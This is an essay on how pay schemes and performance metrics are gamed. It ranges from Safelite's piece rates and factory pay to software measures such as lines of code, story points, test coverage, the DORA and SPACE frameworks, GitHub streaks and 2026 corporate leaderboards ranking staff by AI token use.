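However, Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, found the reverse in a review of 146 studies. Individual incentives improved quality measures by 0.39 standard deviations and quantity measures by 0.28. The results may differ because some incentives reward quality directly. The Chinese experiment is better evidence of what happens to quality when pay depends only on a count, because the review averages over all kinds of incentives.

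The reviews also disagree on whether incentives do much at all. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 papers in economics journals and corrected for the tendency to publish positive results. The remaining effect was zero or tiny in field experiments and a correlation of about 0.07 in laboratory experiments. They pooled studies of work with studies of school grades, games and blood donation, and included only experiments, which leaves out before-and-after studies like Lazear's. Their findings don't overturn the Safelite result, but they are a good reason not to budget for a 44% gain.

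### Why most factories gave up piece rates

Factories have largely abandoned piece rates, which suggests that they don't work as well everywhere as they did at Safelite. Most American factory workers were on piece rates in the late nineteenth century, but only 14% of manufacturing employees were by the 1980s, and less than 5% of workers were by 2003. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010) argue in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* that piece rates stopped suiting factories because manufacturers began making more kinds of product, changing them more often, keeping less stock and demanding higher quality.

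One company in the study, referred to as Small Parts, made switches and other components for carmakers. It had once produced the same parts for years, so managers and workers could agree on a rate and keep it. By the late 1990s it was changing about 50 designs in a typical year, and each change meant another negotiation. Workers avoided new products because they earned less on them until they had learned the shortcuts. Piece rates also encouraged workers to make more parts than customers had ordered, and gave them no reason to stop and suggest a better way of making the parts.

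The other company, a shoemaker called Big Foot, moved to hourly pay in the early 1990s, while it was expanding its range from 106 styles to 187. Output for a given number of workers fell by nearly a fifth, but the cost of materials per pair also fell, and profit per employee rose by about 18%. Small Parts replaced piece rates at one plant with a bonus based on the plant's overall results, and profit per employee there rose by about 21%. Either change would have looked like a failure to a manager who measured only output.

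These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to pay, because both companies reorganised production at the same time, and Big Foot also removed inspectors and paid new workers less. The study is more convincing on why the old system broke down. A piece rate needs a price for each item, so the more often the items change, the more time a firm spends arguing about prices.

### Austin's case against paying by measurement

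Software work changes even more often than car parts do, and much of its quality is hard to see. In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), the management scholar Robert Austin made the best-known argument against paying for such work by measurement. In his model, a customer benefits from everything a worker does, but the manager can measure only part of it. The worker wants to be paid and also wants to do right by the customer.

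That wish to help the customer keeps the unmeasured work going. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor didn't mind how the hours were divided, whereas Austin's worker would divide them well if left alone. A bonus on the measured part makes the worker try harder, but it also pulls effort away from the rest. Austin argued that the first effect can be larger while the bonus is weak, and that the second becomes larger as the bonus gets stronger.

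Suppose again that a week's programming is worth $100 times the square root of the hours spent fixing bugs multiplied by the hours spent on design. The hours below are invented to show the pattern.

| Bonus for fixes | Hours fixing bugs | Hours on design | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | $1,500 |
| Small | 22 | 14 | about $1,750 |
| Large | 36 | 4 | $1,200 |

The number of fixes goes up at every step, so the manager sees steady progress even as the work becomes less valuable than it was without a bonus. A manager whose own boss looks at the same number has little reason to investigate.

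In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau described his study of a state employment agency whose staff interviewed job seekers and tried to match them with jobs. The agency judged the staff by the number of interviews they held, so they held as many as they could and spent too little time finding anyone a job. In the terms used here, this was neglect. The agency then added more measures, including how many people the staff referred to employers and how many they placed. Some staff responded by hiding job openings from their colleagues so that they could fill the openings themselves. Counting placements was an improvement, because placing people was the agency's purpose, but it left out the help that staff gave each other.

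Austin distinguished measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant to inform them, and he did not conclude that managers should stop measuring. A team might count its bugs by component to decide which part of the program to rewrite, without rewarding or blaming anyone. But the same figures can serve both purposes, and staff who have seen managers use numbers against people won't believe a promise that these are only for information. One remedy is to combine the data so that the team still learns which component is failing but nobody can pick out or rank individual programmers.

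### Does an unmeasured part always spoil the scheme?

Safelite's profits rose under a piece rate that paid nothing for being polite or for sweeping broken glass out of the customer's car. This is a counterexample to a common reading of Austin, that a scheme will fail if any part of the job goes unmeasured.

Austin's defenders can reply that he meant the critical parts of a job, and that the rule on repairs took care of the critical part of fitting a windshield. That is fair, but it makes the claim less useful for prediction. Unless managers can say in advance which parts are critical, they can explain any failure by finding a critical part that nobody measured, and any success by saying there was no such part. A better test is to ask what would happen if the worker ignored the unmeasured part for six months. A rude installer might lose Safelite some customers. If programmers ignored design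 for that long, every later change to the program could become slower and riskier.

Customers can also do the measuring for the manager. At Safelite, they noticed when a windshield failed and complained, at almost no cost to the company. Software customers likewise complain when a program crashes, but they can't report that the code has become hard to change, because they never see it.

Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur and former Microsoft manager, brought a stronger version of Austin's argument to a wide audience in his essay *The Econ 101 Management Method* (2006). He argued that a firm at first gets what it wanted from a new measure, because nobody has worked out how to cheat, but ends up worse off than before once everyone learns how. In The Defect Black Market, all of this happens within a week.

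At Safelite, the gain grew instead. Lazear's estimates, with the exact conversion, put output about 34% higher at the time of the switch and about 73% higher a year later. Slower installers were leaving in the meantime, which probably explains part of the increase, and the records cover only 19 months. Still, the installers seem to have been learning to fit windows faster. They had little to gain from learning to cheat, since a customer was waiting for every window and a bad one came back at the installer's expense. So a second phase like Spolsky's depends on workers having a way to cheat that they can learn.

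Spolsky also argued that bonuses weaken motivation. Most programmers already want to write good code, he wrote, and if a firm pays them for it, they come to think they do it for the money. Money is the weaker motive, so they care less, and they may stop caring altogether when the bonus ends. In an earlier essay, *Incentive Pay Considered Harmful* (2000), he relied on the writer Alfie Kohn's claim that people who expect a reward do worse than people who expect none.

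Kohn's claim is wrong as a general statement about output. The review by Jenkins and colleagues found that people with financial incentives tended to do more work, and Safelite's installers did too. Lazear overstated the opposite case when he wrote that his data "unambiguously" refuted the idea that paying people can reduce output. Data from one company's installers can't show whether it does so for people who choose a job because they enjoy it.

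Cerasoli and colleagues' findings support a milder version of Spolsky's argument. Interest in the work predicted performance whether or not there was an incentive, so rewards don't simply destroy that interest. But it predicted performance less strongly when the reward depended directly on performance, as a bonus per bug does. These correlations don't prove that the reward caused the difference, but they suggest that a bonus is riskier when a firm relies on its staff to care about quality it can't check.

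### Putting bug fixing to the test

Safelite could trace bad work to the person who did it, its installers could not create the work they were paid for, and its jobs were similar enough to price in advance. A manager considering paying by the count can check whether the work meets the same three conditions, none of which holds for bug fixing in an ordinary software team.

A bad windshield usually fails soon, and only one person fitted it, whereas a bad fix may cause no trouble until someone changes another part of the program months later. The team's records show who wrote each line, but the fault may come from two changes that were each harmless alone. If programmers lose money for faulty fixes, they will argue about whose change was to blame. Helper and colleagues expect the same arguments in factories that tie pay to high standards of quality. A firm could require programmers to redo a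 fix without a bonus when the same bug comes back. That would catch fixes that plainly don't work, but not fixes that work today and make later changes harder.

Safelite's installers had no practical way to profit from breaking windshields. A central office took customers' calls and assigned the jobs, so an installer who cracked a windshield could not count on being sent to replace it. The most serious difference in software is that programmers write the code in which the bugs appear and can often choose which ones to fix, so they can create bugs and then be paid to fix them. The firms' interests also differ, since Safelite wanted to replace more windows, whereas a software firm would prefer to have fewer bugs in the first place.

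Car windows also come in a limited number of types. The trade had standard figures for how difficult each job was, 3.4 hours for a windshield and 1.5 for other windows, so Safelite could vary its rates by type of job. Nobody has such figures for bugs. One bug may take ten minutes and the next two weeks, and often the only way to find out is to fix them. If the rate is flat, programmers will take the easy ones, which is padding. If the firm sets a price for each bug, it will have the problem that Small Parts had with new products, and will have it more often because almost every bug is new.

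A firm can get closer to Safelite's position by hiring outside contractors to clear a fixed list of old bugs. The contractors didn't write the code and can't add to the list, so they gain nothing by planting bugs, and the firm can refuse to pay until each fix passes its tests. They would still start with the easy bugs and might leave the hard ones. The firm could prevent that by paying only when the whole list is done, but it would then be paying a fixed price for the project rather than a rate per bug.

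## Choosing what to count in a software team

A manager who has decided against paying for bug fixes may still want a number to judge programmers by. The usual choices are lines of code, commits, pull requests, bugs by severity, story points and test coverage. Programmers can raise all of these with little effort, but how they do it and how much damage it causes differ for each one.

### Lines of code, commits and pull requests

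Lines of code are used as a measure of how much software a programmer has built. The easiest way to raise the count is to pad the code, for example by copying a passage instead of reusing it. Colleagues then have to read and maintain the extra lines. The count also penalises tidying up. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) gives the example of replacing 2,000 lines of tangled logic with 200 clean ones, which improves the code but lowers the count.

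The evidence that programmers pad their code for rewards is anecdotal, like the report about AT&T's overlong programs. ShiftMag's *McKinsey says they can measure developer productivity. Kent Beck says they can't* repeats another story, that Elon Musk wanted to decide layoffs at Twitter by counting lines of code. A surprise count leaves no time for padding, but it still favours whoever already wrote the longest code.

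A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves to a project's history. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer asks colleagues to review and accept. A count of either is meant to measure finished work, and the easiest way to raise it is to split one piece of work into several commits or pull requests. Each extra pull request takes up a reviewer's time and requires another run of the automated tests.

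The best evidence of splitting comes from Uber, which built a dashboard that included the number of diffs (similar to pull requests) its engineers produced. *Measuring developer productivity?* (2023), by Gergely Orosz and Kent Beck, reports that engineers created far more diffs while the number of lines written changed little, and that the cost of testing the diffs rose. Some managers set monthly targets, which engineers met easily by making their diffs smaller. This is an anecdote without figures, but it is better than most because splitting would produce the same pattern of more diffs with little change in lines written. Strategize Your Career's *The token leaderboard trap*, by an Amazon engineer, also describes engineers breaking a piece of work into ten small pull requests that only added overhead.

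Small pull requests are easier to review, so they aren't always a sign of gaming. Orosz and Beck suggest that programmers privately aim to merge one a day, but say it would be a disaster if managers judged them by that target. A manager can often tell good practice from splitting work to raise the count by asking whether each piece would be worth having if the rest never arrived.

### Bugs closed and bugs by severity

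The number of bugs closed is meant to measure repairs. Apart from planting bugs, the easiest way to raise it is to close reports without fixing anything, for instance by marking them as not worth fixing. *Whack the Mole*, a guide to handling bugs, describes a large project whose management announced that developers had cut the bug list from about a thousand to six hundred. The developers could either fix bugs or remove them from the list, so the drop doesn't show how many they fixed.

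Some firms count only serious bugs, to keep attention on the faults that hurt customers most. But somebody has to decide which bugs are serious, and changing a label takes seconds. *When Bugs Become an Organizational Smell + Problem* describes a workplace where a product owner (the person who decides what a team builds) lost part of his bonus if his product had more than one high-priority bug in a quarter. Staff spent hours in meetings about how to classify bugs, and labels went from high to medium and back. Some bugs ended up with a lower priority and others on another team's list. The organisation eventually dropped the target.

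The bonus fell as the count rose, so the product owner gained by making fewer bugs qualify, the reverse of padding. *Whack the Mole* describes a larger example, in which a company found 2,000 bugs in its most serious category and set out to reduce that number by 60%. Its teams, whose rewards depended on the result, moved about 60% of the bugs into the second category. Both are anecdotes about unnamed organisations, but they describe the same response to the same kind of target.

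Relabelling can waste bonus money and also disrupt the order of repairs. Teams use the labels to decide what to fix first, so a serious bug labelled as minor will wait longer.

### Story points and test coverage

Story points are a team's own estimates of the size of its tasks, and the total it completes in a few weeks serves as a measure of its speed. The easiest way to raise the total is to estimate higher. A team that starts calling every 5-point task an 8 will complete 60% more points for the same work. *The Dev Metrics Game*, Di Chiappari's half-joking playbook for programmers, advises inflating the estimates gradually and holding a meeting to reset them when the inflation becomes too obvious.

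In *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, Forsgren, Storey and colleagues worry more about neglected work. They expect a team rated only on story points to stop helping other teams and training new developers. Both dangers are plausible, but neither source gives data on how common they are.

Test coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its automated tests. It is used as a measure of how thoroughly the team has tested the program, but it records only which lines ran, and the tests may not have checked the results. For example, a test can run the code that calculates delivery charges and ignore the answer. That test raises coverage but would still pass if every charge were wrong. Reporting the higher figure is close to making a false claim, because readers will assume a check that never took place.

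A team can also raise coverage by adding code that is easy to test. Suppose tests run 600 of a program's 1,000 lines, so coverage is 60%. If the team adds 1,000 simple lines and tests them all, coverage rises to 80% (1,600 of 2,000 lines), but the same 400 lines remain untested. These examples are based on how coverage is calculated, not on documented cases.

A better check is mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in a copy of the program and records how many make a test fail. Tests that don't check the program's output will miss most of the faults.

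### GitHub's streak counter

The best study of how programmers respond to a count involves no bonus. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, used to show two counters on each user's profile, one for the number of days in a row the user had contributed and one for the user's longest such streak. On 19 May 2016 GitHub removed both without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used the removal as a natural experiment. Because nobody could prepare for it, a sudden change in behaviour straight afterwards was probably a response to losing the counters.

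Researchers reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers, who had together made more than 290 million contributions. They included only developers whose location they could infer, because they needed each person's time zone to know when each day began.

Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017.

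Weekend work also fell, but only slightly over the longer term. The share of contributions that developers made at weekends went from 21.88% in the year before the removal to 21.79% in the year after. Among developers who had a streak of at least 20 days, it went from 24.33% to 23.99%. The immediate drop looks much larger. Moldon and colleagues compared the two weeks before the removal with the two weeks after and estimated a fall of 3.65 percentage points among active developers. They found no drop as large when they repeated the test on earlier weeks of 2016. But the estimate varies with the window, from nearly 10 points with one week on each side to 2.4 with three. The first full week after the removal ended with the Memorial Day weekend in the United States, which may explain part of the drop.

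The clearest sign of gaming is the share of days on which a developer made exactly one contribution, the minimum needed to keep a streak alive. In streaks of 60 days or more, these made up 36% of days before the streak counter was removed and 32% afterwards. They were most common towards the end of a streak, where their share fell from over 40% to about 36%. The counter may therefore have caused about four single-contribution days in every hundred days of a long streak. Developers had other reasons for most of their single-contribution days, since they kept having them after the counter was removed.

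Developers also seem to have copied each other. Before the removal, 25% of developers with a streak of at least 32 days were connected on GitHub to someone else with one, compared with 11% a year later. Part of that fall reflects the smaller number of long streaks, but these developers' tendency to be connected also weakened after allowing for this. For streaks of only eight days, one of the two measures of that tendency did not fall.

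A number on a profile page can affect when people work and lead some of them to do the minimum that counts, even if nobody pays them for it. The effect was small for the average developer and larger for those who cared about their streaks. Developers still had some financial incentive, because employers look at GitHub profiles when they hire. Moldon and colleagues think it unlikely that a contribution made just to save a streak was useful, which is reasonable, but the study didn't measure the quality of contributions.

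### DORA's delivery measures

Many firms have turned from counting individual output to the measures developed by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research team. These describe how quickly and safely a team's changes reach users. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, lists five, and a team can improve each of them without improving its software:

- **Change lead time** runs from the moment a programmer commits a change to the moment it goes live. A programmer can shorten it by working for two weeks and committing everything on the last day.
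- **Deployment frequency** is how often the team releases changes. Splitting one release into several raises it.
- **Failed deployment recovery time** is how long the team takes to recover from a release that needs immediate repair. The team can declare the problem solved when the service is only partly back, and log the rest as a new incident.
- **Change fail rate** is the share of releases that need immediate repair. The team can argue that a failure had some other cause, or add harmless releases to dilute the failures.
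- **Deployment rework rate** is the share of releases that are unplanned and follow an incident. The team can hold a repair back and include it in the next planned release.

The evidence that teams do these things is again anecdotal. Di Chiappari describes a technical lead who raised deployment frequency by 300% in a quarter by breaking every feature into tiny pull requests, and was soon promoted. *DORA Metrics* (2022), a practitioner's essay, describes teams arguing for twenty minutes over whether something was "really an incident". The definitions leave room for such arguments. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA narrowed its recovery measure in 2023 to exclude failures with outside causes, such as a data centre losing power. That made the measure more precise, but it also gave teams a reason to attribute failures to outside causes.

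Advocates of these measures usually recommend watching speed and failures together, so that a team can't improve one at the expense of the other. This helps detect a team that rushes, but not one that splits its work into smaller releases. Suppose a team makes 50 releases in a month and five of them fail, a rate of 10%. If it splits the same work into 200 releases and five still fail, deployment frequency has quadrupled and the change fail rate has dropped to 2.5%. Both measures have improved, but customers have had as many failures as before. A manager should therefore also look at the number of failures and how long they lasted.

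DORA's main argument for its measures is that teams that do well on them tend to work in more successful organisations. DX's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics* points out that the original research used survey data. Respondents probably had little to gain from a flattering number, unlike a team whose bonus depends on one. Harvey warns against making the measures targets, and as with other counts, the past correlation is a poor guide to what happens once they are.

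The engineer Bryan Finster bought six cases of *Accelerate*, the 2018 book that made the DORA metrics popular, for executives at his company. Directors then began comparing teams by the metrics, and DX quotes him saying that some teams spent two days a month collecting them. In *How DevOps teams are using—and abusing—DORA metrics*, Finster argues that ranking teams harms the business because they work on different products under different conditions.

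### The SPACE framework

Forsgren and colleagues proposed a broader approach called SPACE, after its five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. They advise choosing measures from at least three dimensions, with at least one measure based on developers' reports of their own experience. For example, a team that already counts commits might also track how long it takes to merge a pull request and survey developers on how productive they feel. The measures should be in tension with each other, so that the team can see when one improves at the expense of another.

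People can game these measures too. They can raise their activity counts by splitting commits and pull requests into smaller ones. They can improve a performance measure such as the absence of bugs by not reporting any. If a firm measures collaboration by the number of review comments, reviewers can quibble about spacing, and Di Chiappari jokes that a programmer could write questionable code to give colleagues more to comment on. A programmer can improve efficiency, measured as uninterrupted time, by refusing to help anyone. Firms often use retention as a sign of satisfaction, and Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that some managers protect their retention figures by blocking staff from transferring.

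Surveys of developers can also be gamed, as Beck saw during his seven years at Facebook. In his article with Orosz, he recalls that the company's surveys were useful for about a year. The company then combined the answers into a single score, which began to appear in managers' performance reviews. Later each manager's score became the average of their staff's scores, and directors pressed managers to raise it. Managers offered good reviews in return for top marks, and directors cut teams with poor scores. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that using the survey to judge managers spoiled it, because the earlier surveys had worked.

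SPACE is therefore better suited to finding problems than to setting pay. Forsgren and colleagues recommend reporting only anonymous results for whole teams, which removes most of an individual's reason to cheat. Their suggestion that a team could eventually replace lines of code with something like the number of commits is less convincing, because commit counts are just as easy to inflate.

### McKinsey against Beck and Orosz

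In August 2023 the consultancy McKinsey argued in *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* that firms could measure individual developers. It proposed adding several measures to DORA and SPACE. One was the share of time developers spend writing, building and testing code, rather than releasing it or doing other chores. Another, called contribution analysis, used a proprietary formula to assess how much each person contributed to the team's list of tasks. The article set off a heated dispute, as LeadDev's *What McKinsey got wrong about developer productivity* (2023) describes.

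Beck, who created the software development method extreme programming, called McKinsey's article too "absurd and naive" to criticise in detail. His reply with Orosz divides software work into four stages. Effort, such as planning and coding, leads to output, such as a new feature. The output changes what customers do, which is the outcome, and that change brings in revenue, which is the impact. Measuring at an earlier stage makes it easier to credit one person, but also easier for that person to game the number. Beck and Orosz argued that nearly everything McKinsey had added measured effort or output.

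The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. McKinsey also warned against counting lines of code or commits, and said that deployment frequency should not be used to judge individuals. Orosz and Beck accepted that chief executives were entitled to ask what engineering achieved, just as they ask about sales and recruitment. They suggested that each team deliver something to customers every week, and that firms judge teams by the business results the teams had committed to.

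Outcomes can be gamed as well. In the second part of their reply, *Measuring developer productivity* (2023), Beck and Orosz describe a salesperson who timed deals to meet a quota, much like the salespeople in Holmström's example. They also describe a recruiter who persuaded every candidate to accept, apparently by promising engineers bonuses ten times what they later received. Measuring later in the chain makes some kinds of gaming harder, but a firm still has to check how people got their results.

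Beck concluded that measuring developer productivity is "not possible", because nobody can work out how much more profit one programmer created than another. But he and Orosz say that a hands-on manager can immediately name the best and worst performers. They dispute whether a formula improves on that judgement, and McKinsey's evidence doesn't settle the question. McKinsey said that nearly 20 companies had used its approach and reported improvements such as 20 to 30% fewer customer-reported defects. It gave no comparison with similar companies, and the approach included changes to tools and working practices that could have reduced defects without anyone scoring individuals.

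In one of McKinsey's own examples, a company found that its most talented developers were spending "excessive" time on design sessions and on coordinating between teams, so it changed their roles to let them write more code. That may have been right for that company. But if a firm scores people by time spent coding, design will look like waste, and the best developers will learn to neglect it.

### What AI-written code has done to the counts

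AI coding tools have made lines of code and pull requests much easier to produce. According to DX's *Lines of code*, the share of code written by AI rose from 24% to 52.7% over three quarters, and pull requests nearly doubled in size. Thoughtworks' *Coding throughput as a measure of productivity* (2026) reports developers generating "AI busywork" to hit targets for such counts. Some firms now rank staff by the AI tokens they use, which measures only consumption.

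The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI use accounted for a 46% increase, but this figure is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

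They also checked whether developers were splitting their work and concluded that this was not the main explanation. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Output changed little when the target was announced, but it rose as each developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The target also covered the whole company, which gave any one developer less reason to cheat than a personal bonus would.

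The size test is weaker than it would have been before AI. If a programmer splits one change in two and an AI tool writes each half at twice the length, the number of pull requests doubles and their size stays the same. The timing is better evidence that the rise was genuine, but as He and colleagues acknowledge, none of their checks measures what the extra code achieved. Pull requests for bug fixes also increased faster than those for new features, and we can't tell from the data whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

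Reviewing declined most. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the company was also producing about three times as many pull requests, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This suggests that obvious faults didn't become more common, but it doesn't show whether the code will be hard to change in two years. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) summarises an earlier study that gives some reason to worry. In that study, open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor worked faster for a short time, but had lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from automated checks.

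Counting commits can make reviewers look idle. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The projects gained code and pull requests, but their core contributors made 19% fewer commits and did 6.5% more reviewing. This could equally be a sign that experienced people were doing the work the projects now needed most, although the title describes it as a fall in productivity. A manager who paid by the commit would have cut their pay.

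*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) recommends that firms using AI pair DORA's measures with the cost of each accepted change and the amount of code that has to be reworked. Pairing measures also helps with older counts. The companion measures below are useful only while nobody is paid by them, since programmers would otherwise game them too.

| Count | Cheapest way to raise or improve it | Companion measure that would expose it |
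|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Write longer code or copy passages | Share of duplicated or unused code |
| Commits and pull requests | Split one change into several | Share of pull requests that would be useful alone, judged from a sample |
| Bugs closed | Close reports without fixing anything | Bugs that customers report again |
| Serious bugs (fewer is better) | Relabel them as minor or move them to another team | Severity ratings by someone with no stake in the count |
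| Story points | Estimate every task higher | New estimates of old tasks, made without seeing the originals |
| Test coverage | Run code without checking the results | Share of deliberately planted faults that the tests catch |
| Change lead time | Commit only when the work is finished | Time from starting a task to releasing it |
| Deployment frequency | Split releases or add trivial ones | Number of useful changes that reach customers |
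| Change fail rate | Add harmless releases or reclassify failures | Total hours of disruption for customers |
| Recovery time | Declare the problem solved early | New incidents with the same cause within a week |
| Developer satisfaction score | Offer good reviews for high marks | Anonymous survey that managers can't see by team |

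## Ranking employees by how much AI they use

In early 2026 several large technology companies were ranking their staff by how many AI tokens they used, and some staff climbed the rankings by giving AI pointless work. AI suppliers measure and bill usage in tokens, which are small units of text. Using as many as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". By August, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Uber had closed their rankings or begun to limit spending.

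### Why firms counted tokens

The firms wanted to know whether AI was helping their engineers, but the value of an engineer's work is hard to measure. Amazon's senior engineers wrote in a memo, which Amazon vice-president Terkowitz published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership* (2026), that they would rather judge work by its long-term results, but that these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. In some cases they had therefore used token counts and adoption rates instead. Such figures are easy to collect because suppliers already count tokens to bill for them.

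Companies that had spent heavily on AI also wanted to show that their staff used it. Some of the encouragement to use AI came from people who profit when others use more tokens. Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’* quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March 2026 that he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer earning $500,000 a year spent less than $250,000 on tokens.

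### The record at each company

One Meta employee built the best-known ranking from company data and called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, which Gergely Orosz cites in his newsletter *The Pulse*. Orosz calculated that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's listed prices, and guessed that Meta's discounted bill could still have exceeded $100 million. The ranking disappeared in April, within days of The Information's report.

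Microsoft had a similar ranking from January. According to Orosz, very senior engineers were among the top five and vice-presidents among the top 20, although neither group had been writing much code.

An engineer at Salesforce told him about a program that showed staff their own spending on AI coding tools, updated every 15 minutes. It also showed the minimum the company expected, which was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Staff could look up what any colleague had spent.

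Amazon aimed to have more than 80% of its developers using AI every week. Early in 2026 it also began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. On 12 May the Financial Times reported that employees were gaming the count, in *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Later that month Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that gave staff scores and badges for using tools such as Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding assistant.

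Uber ranked whole teams by AI use. *Nobody Won the Token Race*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, says that 32% of Uber's engineers used AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) to write code in February, and 84% did in March. By the end of April, Uber had spent its entire AI budget for 2026. In June it capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, as Rogelberg reported in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (2026), though Tech Trenches says the cap applied to each tool separately. The blog also says that the average engineer spent $150 to $250 a month and heavy users $500 to $2,000. If so, the cap affected only the heaviest users.

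Other companies ran smaller versions. According to Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026), Disney ranked about 4,800 technology staff by tokens and set them usage goals and streaks, similar to the streaks GitHub had removed from its profiles ten years earlier. Duolingo, a language-learning company, made AI use part of staff evaluations. According to Tech Trenches, it reversed the decision after staff objected that this rewarded using the tool rather than getting results.

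The companies have confirmed only part of this. Uber said its budget had run out. Amazon acknowledged that KiroRank existed, but a spokesperson said employees had built it as a trial and the company had never formally approved it. The accounts of gaming come almost entirely from unnamed employees. They are fairly credible, because staff at several companies described the same tricks and some admitted to using them. But no company has published an estimate of how many tokens were wasted, so gaming could have been a small part of these bills or most of them.

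### How employees raised the number

One Microsoft engineer told Orosz about three ways they raised their AI use. They asked AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking up the answers. They also had AI build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use, then threw them away, and gave it jobs that would have been much faster by hand. The engineer was fairly new and worried about job security, and wanted to avoid looking like a light user rather than to top the ranking.

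At Salesforce, developers asked AI to build products unrelated to their work. Many also looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. That is a sensible way for one person to avoid attention, but it raises the average that everyone else is aiming for. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by 80% in a year without any extra work.

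Amazon employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to run unnecessary tasks. Engineers at Meta described agents that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. One of them also linked some service outages to carelessly generated AI code, and suspected that a developer responsible had cared more about the quantity of code than its quality.

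Asking AI for something already in the documentation is padding, since it adds tokens to real work. Building an unwanted prototype is manufacture. None of these accounts describes staff making false claims, probably because the supplier counts the tokens, so staff can't easily report ones they haven't used. But accurate counting didn't protect the company, which still had to pay for every wasted token.

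Running up tokens is also much easier than planting bugs, since an employee can set an agent running in a few minutes and leave it on overnight. In the earlier model of a bug bonus, the easier bugs were to plant, the less harm each had to do to make paying no bonus the best choice. Running up tokens takes almost no effort and costs the firm at least the price of the tokens, so if most staff are willing to game the count, the firm shouldn't reward token use at all.

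### Why Amazon's assurance did not stop it

Amazon told its staff that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations. Several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching the figures anyway. They had some reason to think so, because managers could still see a team's figures after Amazon stopped showing them to everyone. A person familiar with the matter said that Amazon discouraged managers from judging performance by tokens, which is weaker than preventing it.

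Some staff had also heard the opposite from their own managers. In *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, one employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after management told them they weren't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) adds that management told them this during a performance review. The manager may not have been looking at token counts, but an employee criticized for this is unlikely to ignore the one number that measures AI use.

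Even employees who thought the promise was probably true had little reason to rely on it. Setting up an agent took only a few minutes and Amazon paid for the tokens, whereas their careers could suffer if they trusted the promise and it was false. Recent layoffs made that risk look worse. Amazon had cut 30,000 jobs in a round that continued into January 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. Austin's distinction between measuring to inform and measuring to motivate is hard to maintain in these conditions, because staff have to guess which one their manager is doing.

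Some employees competed for fun rather than for their performance reviews, and a promise about reviews does not make a ranking less fun. The employee who cheated after the review said that automating prompts to get the highest possible total was "the most fun I've had at work". When Amazon announced that it was closing KiroRank, many of the comments from staff were requests to bring it back.

### The defenders' case

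The best argument for counting usage is that people are slow to change how they work. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, was worried by Amazon's ranking but told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which has its own ranking, conceded token counts were imperfect but valued them for turning adoption into a game.

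May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, went further. Infobae reports that she accepted that people could manipulate their token counts and that some of the usage was worthless, and said this was fine. One of her employees used almost 11 billion tokens in March, at a cost of more than $50,000. The top users get applause on the company's messaging system and sometimes a gift card. Her position is consistent if rapid adoption is worth the waste, but her company sells AI, so it has more to gain from heavy use than most companies do.

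The rise at Uber from 32% to 84% in a month fits the claim that rankings spread a tool quickly, but it is weak evidence. AI coding tools were improving at the time, and there is no similar company without a ranking to compare Uber with. Amazon said it closed KiroRank because adoption was now widespread and the ranking had served its purpose. Some employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost, but all of these reasons could be true.

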